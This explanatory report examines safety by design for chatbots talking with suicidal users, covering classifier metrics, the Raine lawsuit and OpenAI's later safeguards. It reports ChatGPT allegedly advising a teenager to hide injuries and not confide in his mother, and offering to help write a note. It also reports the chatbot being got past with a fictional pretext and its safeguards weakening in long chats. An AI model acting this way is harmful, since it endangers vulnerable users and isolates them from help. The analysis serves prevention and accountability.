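# Safety by Design in Conversational AI When a User's Wellbeing Is at Risk

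## What safety by design means, and how crisis response works

Safety by design means anticipating and reducing a product's likely harms during its design, with someone accountable for the result. The idea comes from the engineering of physical goods. Australia's online safety regulator has promoted it for online services since 2018, and it now extends to conversational AI systems, or chatbots, which hold open-ended dialogue with a user. These include general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many sessions.

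Safety by design is especially difficult when users are in crisis. People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, often when no clinician is available, and most of these chatbots are not health services. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 News reported in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that October, which implies about 1.2 million such people a week. OpenAI warned that its estimate might change substantially as its methods improved.

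### From product safety to eSafety's three principles

Engineers who design machinery usually first remove the hazards they can, then put guards around those that remain, and rely on warnings only for hazards they can't remove or guard. Warnings come last because they rely on the person in danger to avoid the hazard.

Introducing Safety by Design as Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant compared online safety with car safety. More than 50 years after the campaign for seatbelts began, drivers take belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes almost for granted, but the online world, she said, "was built for speed". Her office, eSafety, consulted technology companies, charities, parents and young people. The resulting *Safety by Design* sets out three principles, each with practical steps, 18 in all, and contrasts this approach with "retrofitting safeguards" after something has gone wrong.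 The principles are guidance, and Australia's binding duties for chatbots come from separate industry codes and legal notices.

The principle of service provider responsibility is that the burden of safety should never fall solely on the user. User empowerment and autonomy is about users' dignity, so products should serve their best interests and companies should consult the groups most at risk. Transparency and accountability means that companies should publish how they enforce their policies and how well their safety features work.

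eSafety wrote for platforms on which much of the harm comes from other users, hence its steps on community guidelines and moderation. A person alone with a chatbot faces a different hazard, because the product's own replies can do the damage. Most of the steps carry over all the same. eSafety groups them by principle; the table also sorts them by when a chatbot's operator would have to act.

| Principle | Before release | At release | Afterwards |
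|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider responsibility | Name the people accountable for user safety; write a risk and impact assessment that covers suicidal users | Have escalation pathways and a protocol for dealing with support services ready to use | Detect harmful exchanges, sort users' reports by urgency and fix what they reveal |
| User empowerment and autonomy | Consult at-risk groups; check every feature for the users it could hurt most | Switch on the safest settings by default; prompt users at the relevant moment | Tell users what became of their reports and let them appeal |
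| Transparency and accountability | Train everyone who works on the product in user safety; discuss safety standards with experts | Publish policies that users can find and understand | Publish yearly figures on reported abuse and data on whether safety features work |

By this standard, a chatbot that answers every mention of suicide with a phone number does not do much. The number is like a warning label, which engineers use as a last resort, and it leaves the next step to the user.

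IREX's *Safety-by-Design in AI-Powered Tools* (2026), a training module on which eSafety's experts gave feedback, adds measures specific to AI. It recommends that developers attack their own chatbot before deployment to find its weaknesses, keep logs and audit trails, and have humans review high-risk interactions. It also calls for clear pathways for escalating the response when risk appears, from a question or a resource up to human review or contact. One of its examples of a risky product is a companion chatbot that creates dependency by telling users it will always be there for them. That message is a design decision that no crisis filter would catch, so someone has to notice it before launch.

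### What clinicians do when someone may be suicidal

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a spectrum of suicidal ideation, or thoughts of suicide, that runs from a passive wish to be dead, through active thoughts, planning and intent, to preparation and an attempt. People move along it in both directions, sometimes within one conversation. Self-injury without intent to die is a distinct behaviour, though it often occurs in the same people and raises their later risk of suicide.

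Clinicians commonly place a person on this range with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, a systematic review, describes its four sections. The section on severity has five levels:

1. a wish to be dead
2. non-specific active suicidal thoughts
3. suicidal thoughts with a method
4. suicidal intent
5. suicidal intent with a plan

The other sections cover the intensity of the thoughts (how often they come, how long they last, whether the person can control them), behaviour such as preparations and interrupted attempts, and the medical danger of any attempt. The scale gives different professionals a common language. It also shows a weakness in any chatbot that responds the same way at levels 1 and 5.

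Much of the relevant language never mentions suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz point to a psychological theory that the desire for suicide grows from a combination of feeling like a burden and feeling that one doesn't belong. Someone who writes that their family would manage better without them may be expressing the first feeling, and a keyword filter will miss it.

Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) is a method for people who are not clinicians. A trained "gatekeeper", such as a teacher or colleague, asks someone directly whether they are thinking of self-harm and have a plan, persuades them to accept help, and refers them to it. A referral directs the person to outside help but leaves them to make contact. During preparations for Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop, one participant asked whether chatbots might suit the role of gatekeeper better than that of an emergency service. The comparison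 has some appeal because a gatekeeper doesn't have to diagnose anyone.

In safety planning, a clinician and patient together write down the patient's warning signs, coping strategies, social supports and emergency contacts, along with ways to put lethal means out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz note that telling someone to call 988, the US crisis line, is not a safety plan.

In a warm handoff, the first helper connects the person directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research finding that warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. In early 2026, they knew of no AI company that connected users at risk of suicide directly to a human helper. Workshop participants described the handoff as a largely unsolved design problem. Researchers have only begun to study whether people follow a chatbot's referral.

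More escalation does not always make a person safer. Some people avoid crisis lines and don't disclose what they feel because they fear the police or an involuntary hospital stay. Ending the conversation can also be dangerous because it can abandon someone at the worst moment. Four mental health professionals working with Santos and colleagues in 2025 listed five things a safe reply does: it acknowledges the risk, expresses concern, encourages the person to seek help, names a specific resource and invites the person to keep talking. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary, six prominent chatbots did many of these things, but few consistently kept the conversation open or offered practical support.

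### How to measure a detector

Risk has to be detected before a chatbot can respond to it. The detector is often a classifier, a model that sorts messages or conversations into categories, in this case by type or level of risk. Three measures describe how well it works. Sensitivity is the share of risky cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are actually risky.

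Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk. Suppose also that a classifier detects at-risk users with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, two figures invented for this example.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

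The positive predictive value is 1,350 divided by 11,335, or about 12%. Roughly seven of every eight flagged people are false alarms, even though the classifier classifies about 99% of people correctly. A stricter threshold that raises specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000. But if sensitivity then fell to 70%, the classifier would miss 450 people at risk instead of 150.

OpenAI describes the same tradeoff as one between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), and accepts some false positives to get useful recall. False positives also inflate estimates of how common suicidal conversations are. An operator who simply counted flags in the example would report that 1.1% of users were at risk, more than seven times the true figure.

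The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged person. Ten thousand false alarms do little harm if the chatbot only asks a kind question, but they would be disastrous if it sent the police each time. A sensible design therefore has several thresholds, with a low one for gentle responses and a much higher one for anything intrusive.

### Why individual suicide cannot be reliably predicted

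Forecasting whether someone will die by suicide is far harder than recognising that they are expressing suicidal thoughts now. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. The algorithms had a sensitivity of 45% to 82% and a specificity of 91% to 95%.

Those numbers look respectable until one brings in the base rate, the share of a population that has the outcome at all. The calculation starts from the positive likelihood ratio:

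*likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)*

*odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio*

The pooled ratios ran from 6.5 to 9.9, so a ratio of 10 is slightly generous. In the general population, about 0.01% of people die by suicide in a year. A flag that multiplies those odds by ten raises the risk to 0.1%, so 999 of every 1,000 flagged people would not die by suicide that year. Among people leaving hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 2% die by suicide within a year, and the same flag raises that risk to 17%. The risk reaches 66% only for repeated self-harm in that group, a much more common outcome with a base rate of 16%.

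Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than the older questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend offering a needs assessment, treatment for any risk factors that can change, and proven aftercare to everyone in hospital after self-harm.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models and identified five that performed well on data other than those used to build them. However, only 14 of the 167 had been tested this way, and every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using prediction models after self-harm. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that this advice drew on just two studies. They also report the argument that services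 with limited resources have to judge risk somehow, and that without models they rely on clinicians' subjective judgement.

That argument is serious for a hospital but has less force for a chatbot. Most of the models in their review draw on routine data such as health records, and the best predictor of suicide is past behaviour, above all earlier attempts and self-harm. A chatbot usually knows only what the user has typed. It is better designed to respond to whatever level of distress a person is showing than to guess who will die, and it should not withhold help because it estimates the risk to be low.

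### Layers and turns

Safeguards can be placed at three layers, which Saltz and Leibowicz call model, product and policy. At the model layer, developers train the system to reply well and test it for failures. The product layer is what the user sees, such as a banner, a button that dials a crisis line, or a reminder to take a break. The policy layer consists of the rules for automated and human review, including who may see a conversation and when to escalate it.

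The layers can work against each other. A model may have learned to encourage a lonely user to call a friend while the product team has a target for keeping conversations going. The layers also need different tests, and a good result for one is weak evidence that the others work. Trials with users can show whether people notice a banner, for example, but not whether the model's next sentence undermines the banner's message.

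Safeguards tend to weaken over the course of a conversation, which multi-turn tests evaluate as a whole. Single-turn tests cover only one reply to one message, a situation for which companies have had filters for some time. Saltz and Leibowicz recount how the writer Django Ellenhorn, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's refusals by posing as a student doing research. They also cite Judd and colleagues, who found in 2025 that one open model became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of risk.

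Warning signs may also be spread over weeks. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which carry relevant context from one conversation into a later one. These summaries may reveal a decline that no single chat would show, but they keep a record of someone's worst moments. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that memory can also sustain delusions and dependence.

### Evidence of prevention and evidence of reaction

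A company can show that it prevents harm by identifying a hazard before users encounter it, passing a relevant test before release, or demonstrating that fewer users come to harm. Fixes after an incident and counts of actions taken, such as banners shown or conversations reviewed, are evidence of reaction. Repairing faults quickly still matters. But the number of banners shown can rise because detection has improved, because more users are in distress, or because the classifier flags more conversations by mistake, and the count alone doesn't show which.

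In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the severity. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds, a reaction to failures in a product already in use. Two months later, it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. This turned reaction into prevention by using lessons from a released product to decide which hazards to check for before the next release.

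Test scores can also be mistaken for failure rates in ordinary use. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated tests scored its new model at 91% compliance with the behaviour the company wanted, up from 77%. OpenAI had chosen the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it stated that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. ABC7 News wrongly reported the remaining 9% as the rate at which ChatGPT fails to direct people to help.

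OpenAI estimated that replies that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in ordinary use. This estimate is closer to what matters, but it still measures only replies, judged by the company's own standard. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

An announced safeguard may also fail in practice. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it promised to notify parents of dangerous chats. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published that October, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no alert arrived. Alerts may work differently on accounts with a long history, but a parent who has just set up the feature has a new account like those tested.

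The hardest thing to prove is that fewer people come to harm. Such harm is rare and happens outside the chat, and the operator's data doesn't show when a good reply prevented a death. Measuring the effect would require a comparison group or follow-up with users after the conversation ends.

### Three levels of explainability

Explainability here means being able to say what a system does about risk and why it acted in a given case, in terms its audience can check. Users, people examining a single case, and outsiders judging the whole product each need a different explanation.

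A user who sees a crisis message should be able to learn why it appeared, whether a human will read the conversation, and whether anyone will contact the police or a relative. The answers matter to someone who is afraid of being taken to hospital. In August 2025 OpenAI stated that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy, but this can reassure users only if they know about it.

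To explain an escalation, a reviewer needs a record of the messages that raised concern, the category and score the classifier assigned, the threshold in force that day, and the name of whoever made the final decision. Because a score such as 0.93 does not explain the decision by itself, the reviewer also needs to connect a passage in the conversation to a written definition of risk, such as a level on the Columbia scale. Cases that were never escalated need records too, because after a death the family will want to know why nothing was done. These logs would create a privacy risk because they would contain some of the most sensitive things people write, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack protections equivalent to those of US health privacy law.

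Outsiders such as regulators and researchers need documentation of the whole system: how the operator defines risk, how well detection works, what triggers human review and what tests of long conversations found. When Saltz and Leibowicz compared six AI companies in February 2026, all but DeepSeek had public policies on self-harm. The companies were much less consistent in documenting how they detect risk and judge their own success. Participants at the March workshop broadly agreed that it was not enough for labs to grade themselves against their own rubrics.

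Even a published sensitivity figure means little without the definition of risk used to measure it. A classifier that catches 95% of explicit statements of intent may catch very few people who say only that they are a burden. An operator that tested it only on explicit statements could still truthfully report 95% sensitivity.

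## The Raine lawsuit: what a chatbot did with signs of risk

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices. On 26 August they sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. A California law on chatbots is now named after Adam.

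Much of what the public knows about the conversations comes from Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers wrote to win a case and which contains allegations rather than findings. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December 2025, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

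### What Adam disclosed and how ChatGPT replied

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By March 2025, the Raines allege, he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it. Edelson PC sets out this sequence:

| Date | What Adam disclosed | How ChatGPT replied, according to the family |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Loneliness, anxiety and a lack of feeling after two bereavements | Explained emotional numbness and offered to keep talking |
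| December 2024 | That the possibility of suicide calmed him | Told him that many anxious people find comfort in similar thoughts |
| 10 March 2025 | Frequent thoughts of suicide, and preparations he had abandoned | Called this active suicidal ideation and told him his hesitation was worth listening to |
| 22 March | A first attempt | Reassured him, then discussed the method further |
| 24 March | A second attempt, with a photograph of an injury | Expressed sorrow, then advised him on hiding the injury |
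| 27 March | A third attempt, and a wish to leave a sign so that someone would stop him | Warned of the medical danger, but later discouraged him from confiding in his mother and from leaving the sign |
| 4 April | Fresh self-inflicted injuries, with photographs | Gave first aid advice and suggested medical attention, but did not press him when he made light of it |
| 10 April | Worry that his parents would blame themselves | Offered to help him write them a note |
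| 11 April | A photograph of his preparations | Acknowledged their purpose and answered his technical question |

On this account, Adam described suicidal thoughts, preparations and attempts in plain words, so ChatGPT did not have to predict anything. In March it applied the correct clinical term to what he described. Its replies barely changed as the danger grew. It kept offering sympathy and more conversation, sometimes with a suggestion to seek help.

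The family's lawyers accept that ChatGPT often mentioned help. They describe a cycle in which Adam asked about a method, ChatGPT answered, sometimes with crisis resources, and he asked for more. Once, ChatGPT resisted at first but complied when he said he was building a character. It had offered shortly before to help if he was asking for a piece of writing.

The exchange on 27 March is the hardest to defend. Adam proposed a way to make someone notice, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT urged him to keep the matter within the chat. A gatekeeper trained in Question, Persuade, Refer tries to involve other people.

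### What the classifier flagged, and whom it told

OpenAI's moderation classifier scores messages and images by the probability that they contain self-harm or other harmful content. According to Edelson PC, the classifier flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user between conversations, had recorded that he was 16.

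These counts come from the family's lawyers, and they don't prove that anyone at OpenAI saw a score. But if they are accurate, even a strict threshold of 90% would have flagged Adam 23 times. His final photograph scored 0%, although ChatGPT's reply showed that the model had identified its purpose. The lawyers contrast that score with OpenAI's documented claim of up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm. An alert based on the model's interpretation of the conversation, rather than the image classifier's score, might have flagged the photograph.

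The Raines allege that the flags never stopped a conversation, and nothing in their account suggests that the system alerted a human. In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small trained team reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm other people, but it described no such review for users who might harm themselves. In April 2025, there was apparently no one to receive a high score. The company later introduced alerts to parents and trusted contacts.

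### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but might give an answer that broke the company's rules after many messages over a long period.

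OpenAI didn't explain the cause in detail, but the way language models work suggests one. A model produces each reply by continuing the conversation so far. Safety training uses examples to make safe replies more likely, but if most of the examples are short, the effect may not carry over to the two-hundredth message. By then the conversation contains many intimate, agreeable replies, and perhaps some that broke the rules, which make similar replies more likely. The user's first disclosure is now a small part of the text the model receives, or is no longer in it.

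Length would matter even if the safeguards stayed equally strong. Suppose a chatbot replies safely to 99% of risky messages and each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe reply to *n* such messages is:

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be 63% over 100 messages and 98% over 377, the number of flagged messages in the complaint. Real failures aren't independent, because an unsafe reply stays in the conversation and affects the next one.

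Filters that check one message at a time can also miss danger that is clear only from earlier messages. A short question about whether something would work may contain no alarming words, and a claim to be writing fiction looks harmless without the previous week's disclosures. The Raines allege that OpenAI could already analyse whole conversations, and that doing so would have revealed Adam's growing isolation, his research into methods and his farewells.

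The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, also cite OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5, which included scores for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. According to the lawyers, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in multi-turn tests. They infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts and had concealed the danger. The scores alone don't prove concealment, and the multi-turn conversations were harder as well as longer, so length may not explain the whole gap. But OpenAI published the lower score nearly 15 months after releasing GPT-4o and almost four months after Adam's death. A multi-turn test before release could have exposed the hazard in time to delay the product.

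### Defective design and failure to warn

The Raines argue that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn people of its dangers. They make both arguments under strict liability, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness, and under negligence, which requires proof that OpenAI didn't take reasonable care.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journals site, summarises the design claim as an allegation that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. California law also allows a claimant to argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits.

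The alleged defects include a memory feature that was on by default, human-like expressions of empathy, and a tendency to flatter users and prolong conversations. The family also blames changes to OpenAI's written instructions for the model. Edelson PC alleges that until May 2024 the instructions required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content outright. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI instead told it to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked the model to "take extra care". The Raines further allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, reducing months of planned safety testing to a week.

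OpenAI, however, says it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. By that account, it did not replace a refusal rule with empathy in 2024. Internal training records could help show which account is more accurate.

The family's proposed remedy is less convincing than its account of the failures. Its lawyers argue that ChatGPT should have ended the discussion, much as it refuses requests for copyrighted text. But by the standard of the clinicians who worked with Santos and colleagues, a safe reply keeps the conversation open. A chatbot can refuse every request about suicide methods and still talk with the user about what has happened and who could be with them now. The copyright comparison is useful for the narrower question of refusing those requests, since it suggests that OpenAI knew how to make a refusal firm.

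In its failure-to-warn claim, the family argues that OpenAI knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations and hid this from customers. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time", without saying when. The date matters because OpenAI could not have warned customers before it discovered the problem. A clear warning might have led Adam's parents to ask more about his use of ChatGPT, though it would probably have had little effect on Adam himself.

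### OpenAI's defence

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that OpenAI said Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted in the weeks before he died.

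The company also relied on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI argued that Adam's misuse of the product had contributed to the harm.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but they do not excuse the design. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are suicidal, and its developer should plan for that. The terms of use are an even weaker defence. They make a 16-year-old in crisis responsible for his own safety, contrary to eSafety's first principle, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT suggested the fictional pretext that got past its safeguards.

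The 100 referrals and the family's count of 377 flagged messages can both be accurate. But we can't tell from the number of referrals whether Adam contacted anyone as a result, or whether the chatbot's next reply undid the advice.

### Where the case stands

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that the court had coordinated cases about ChatGPT and mental health into a single California proceeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counted 12 that June. By 1 December, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

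A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, so strict product liability would not apply. The Minnesota article notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. The negligence claims don't depend on that classification in the same way. The families respond that they are challenging design decisions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to Court* treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

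One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If the allegations are true, the failure came months after OpenAI had acknowledged the weakness and begun adding safeguards.

### Sophie Rottenberg and the Character.AI suits

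Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in a *New York Times* essay that August that Sophie had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona called Harry. Sophie was seeing a human therapist but told Harry that she had not disclosed her suicidal thoughts to anyone and did not plan to. About two months before her death, she told her parents that she was suicidal, but they learned of her conversations with Harry only after she died.

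By Reiley's account, much of Harry's advice was sound, including its urging that Sophie seek professional help. Reiley complained that the chatbot made it easier for Sophie to hide how ill she was, whereas a human therapist might have had to act. She did not claim that it killed her daughter. Better refusals would not solve that problem of concealment, and neither would parental controls, since Sophie was an adult. Telling her family against her wishes might have made her stop confiding in anything at all.

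Earlier lawsuits against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, also raised the question of design. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the company's characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia and also represents the Raines, emphasised that the ruling kept Google and Character.AI's two founders in the case. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and families in other states on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused a death.

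### The limits of case records

A lawsuit can reveal a sequence of failures that can't be seen in average test scores. Time-stamped transcripts show what a user disclosed, how the chatbot replied and whether its replies changed after a suicide attempt. Courts can also make a company hand over internal documents, which could show who approved the 2024 instructions, what the test results were and when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened.

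Complaints are less reliable than those underlying records. In one passage, Edelson PC dates ChatGPT's offer to help with a note to five days before Adam's death, and in another to the day before. The error may be minor, but the order of events is central to the case. Lawyers on both sides also choose which exchanges to quote.

Thirty-three lawsuits cannot show how often ChatGPT fails. The plaintiffs are people who suffered serious harm, or relatives who discovered the chats and found a lawyer willing to take the case. Courts rarely hear about conversations that helped someone, or about deaths after which nobody searched the person's phone. Calculating a failure rate would require a representative sample of risky conversations, including those that ended safely.

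We also cannot tell from the records what would have saved Adam. A call to his parents after the first attempt might have saved him, or it might have led him to stop telling ChatGPT the truth.

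## ChatGPT after 2025: from hotline messages to trusted contacts

In April 2025, the month Adam Raine died, a high self-harm score in ChatGPT was apparently not sent to anyone. OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A flagged conversation can now reach a trained reviewer and then a parent or friend, if someone set up the connection beforehand.

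### What happens to a risky message

OpenAI has described the steps a risky message may go through, but it has published much less about how well they work.

| Step | What OpenAI has described | What its announcements and help pages leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated systems look for warning signs in the conversation and sometimes in earlier ones | Thresholds, sensitivity and false alarm rates |
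| Change of model | A router may pass the message to a model that handles distress better | What triggers the switch, and how often it happens |
| Reply | The model responds with empathy, withholds self-harm instructions and encourages the user to seek help | The full guides that define a good reply |
| Check on the reply | Classifiers block replies that go against the model's safety training | How many bad replies get through |
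| Crisis resources | ChatGPT gives the number of a local service, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK | How many users make contact |
| Human review | Trained staff assess the case before OpenAI alerts a parent or trusted contact | The size of the team and its written criteria |
| Alert | The parent or contact receives a short message | How many alerts go out, and how many are mistaken |

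ChatGPT's reply matters most because every user gets one without signing up for anything. OpenAI trains its models to refuse the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest cautiously, which it calls safe completion. If someone asks about a suicide method, ChatGPT should therefore refuse to provide it but continue the conversation. The classifiers that check replies are stricter for minors and for people who haven't logged in.

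ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* traces that idea to a study of heavy users that the lab and OpenAI published in March 2025. OpenAI's safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. The company shelved the idea and adopted it months later, after reports of severe harm. Safety by design means taking precautions before such reports, especially when the precaution is as simple as a reminder.

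### Switching models mid-conversation

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Later that month, users of the older GPT-4o model reacted strongly to changes in its replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system decides whether to switch models for each message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

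Routing lets OpenAI protect people who have chosen an older model without waiting for them to change it. But a person who has just disclosed something painful may notice that the replies sound different and not know why. An explanation available only on request is little help to someone who doesn't know to ask. Routing message by message also risks sending a calm message that follows a frightening one back to the original model, unless the router also uses earlier messages. Turley did not say whether it does.

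### The October 2025 results

OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations is its fullest account of how it measures replies. The company defined the types of harm, measured them, had outside experts review the definitions, changed the model and measured again. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's answers or rating them. The results cover three categories:

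| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliance in automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in ordinary use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

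The automated tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category, and the clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies in all. Emotional reliance refers to signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Some users show signs of more than one problem, so the shares overlap.

The automated tests showed a much larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings did. A rise in compliance from 27% to 92% means failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The same calculation gives drops of 94% for emotional reliance and 61% for suicide and self-harm. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse than the first GPT-5 in mental health emergencies, so their comparison should have shown a larger improvement than the automated tests, at least for psychosis and mania.

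The gap doesn't prove that the automated grader was lenient, because the two methods may have used different conversations. Another likely explanation is that OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly shows that the model had learned the guides, while the clinicians could disagree with them. The clinicians also disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases, compared with the half expected from coin tosses. The results for suicide deserve the most confidence because the two methods gave the closest results there.

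For long conversations, OpenAI built a new test from real situations that it expected to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". It did not specify whether this meant replies or whole conversations. If it meant conversations, up to one difficult conversation in 20 would go wrong. If it meant replies, and each were independent, a user who sent 100 risky messages would be almost certain to get at least one bad answer at a 95% rate. The chart published with the figure covers only requests for self-harm instructions, so it leaves out responses such as ChatGPT's alleged advice to Adam not to confide in his mother.

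The MIT lab provided some outside support for the improvement when it found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. A former OpenAI safety lead was less impressed, complaining in DT Next's *Moral hazard* that the company had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. He called for regular reports, perhaps quarterly. OpenAI did compare versions of its model, but it gave no earlier figures for how many users were in distress, so nobody outside the company could see a trend.

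### Recognising risk across conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how the company trains ChatGPT to notice warning signs as they build up, and how safety summaries carry context between chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these summaries, which are short and factual. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

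For suicide and self-harm, safe replies improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% in tests spread over several conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. For threats to other people, they improved by 16% in long single conversations and by 52% over several conversations.

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, which would leave four in ten difficult cases with an unsafe reply, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave only one in ten. The October 2025 post had faults, but it gave both the starting and final rates.

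OpenAI also tested the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score matters more here because a summary could record a novelist's plot as the novelist's own plan. ChatGPT might then treat later questions as signs of risk, and the novelist would not know why. OpenAI did not say how long it keeps a summary or whether users can read and correct one. It did check whether the summaries affected ordinary replies, and found that users had no meaningful preference between those written with the summaries and those written without them.

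### Alerts to parents

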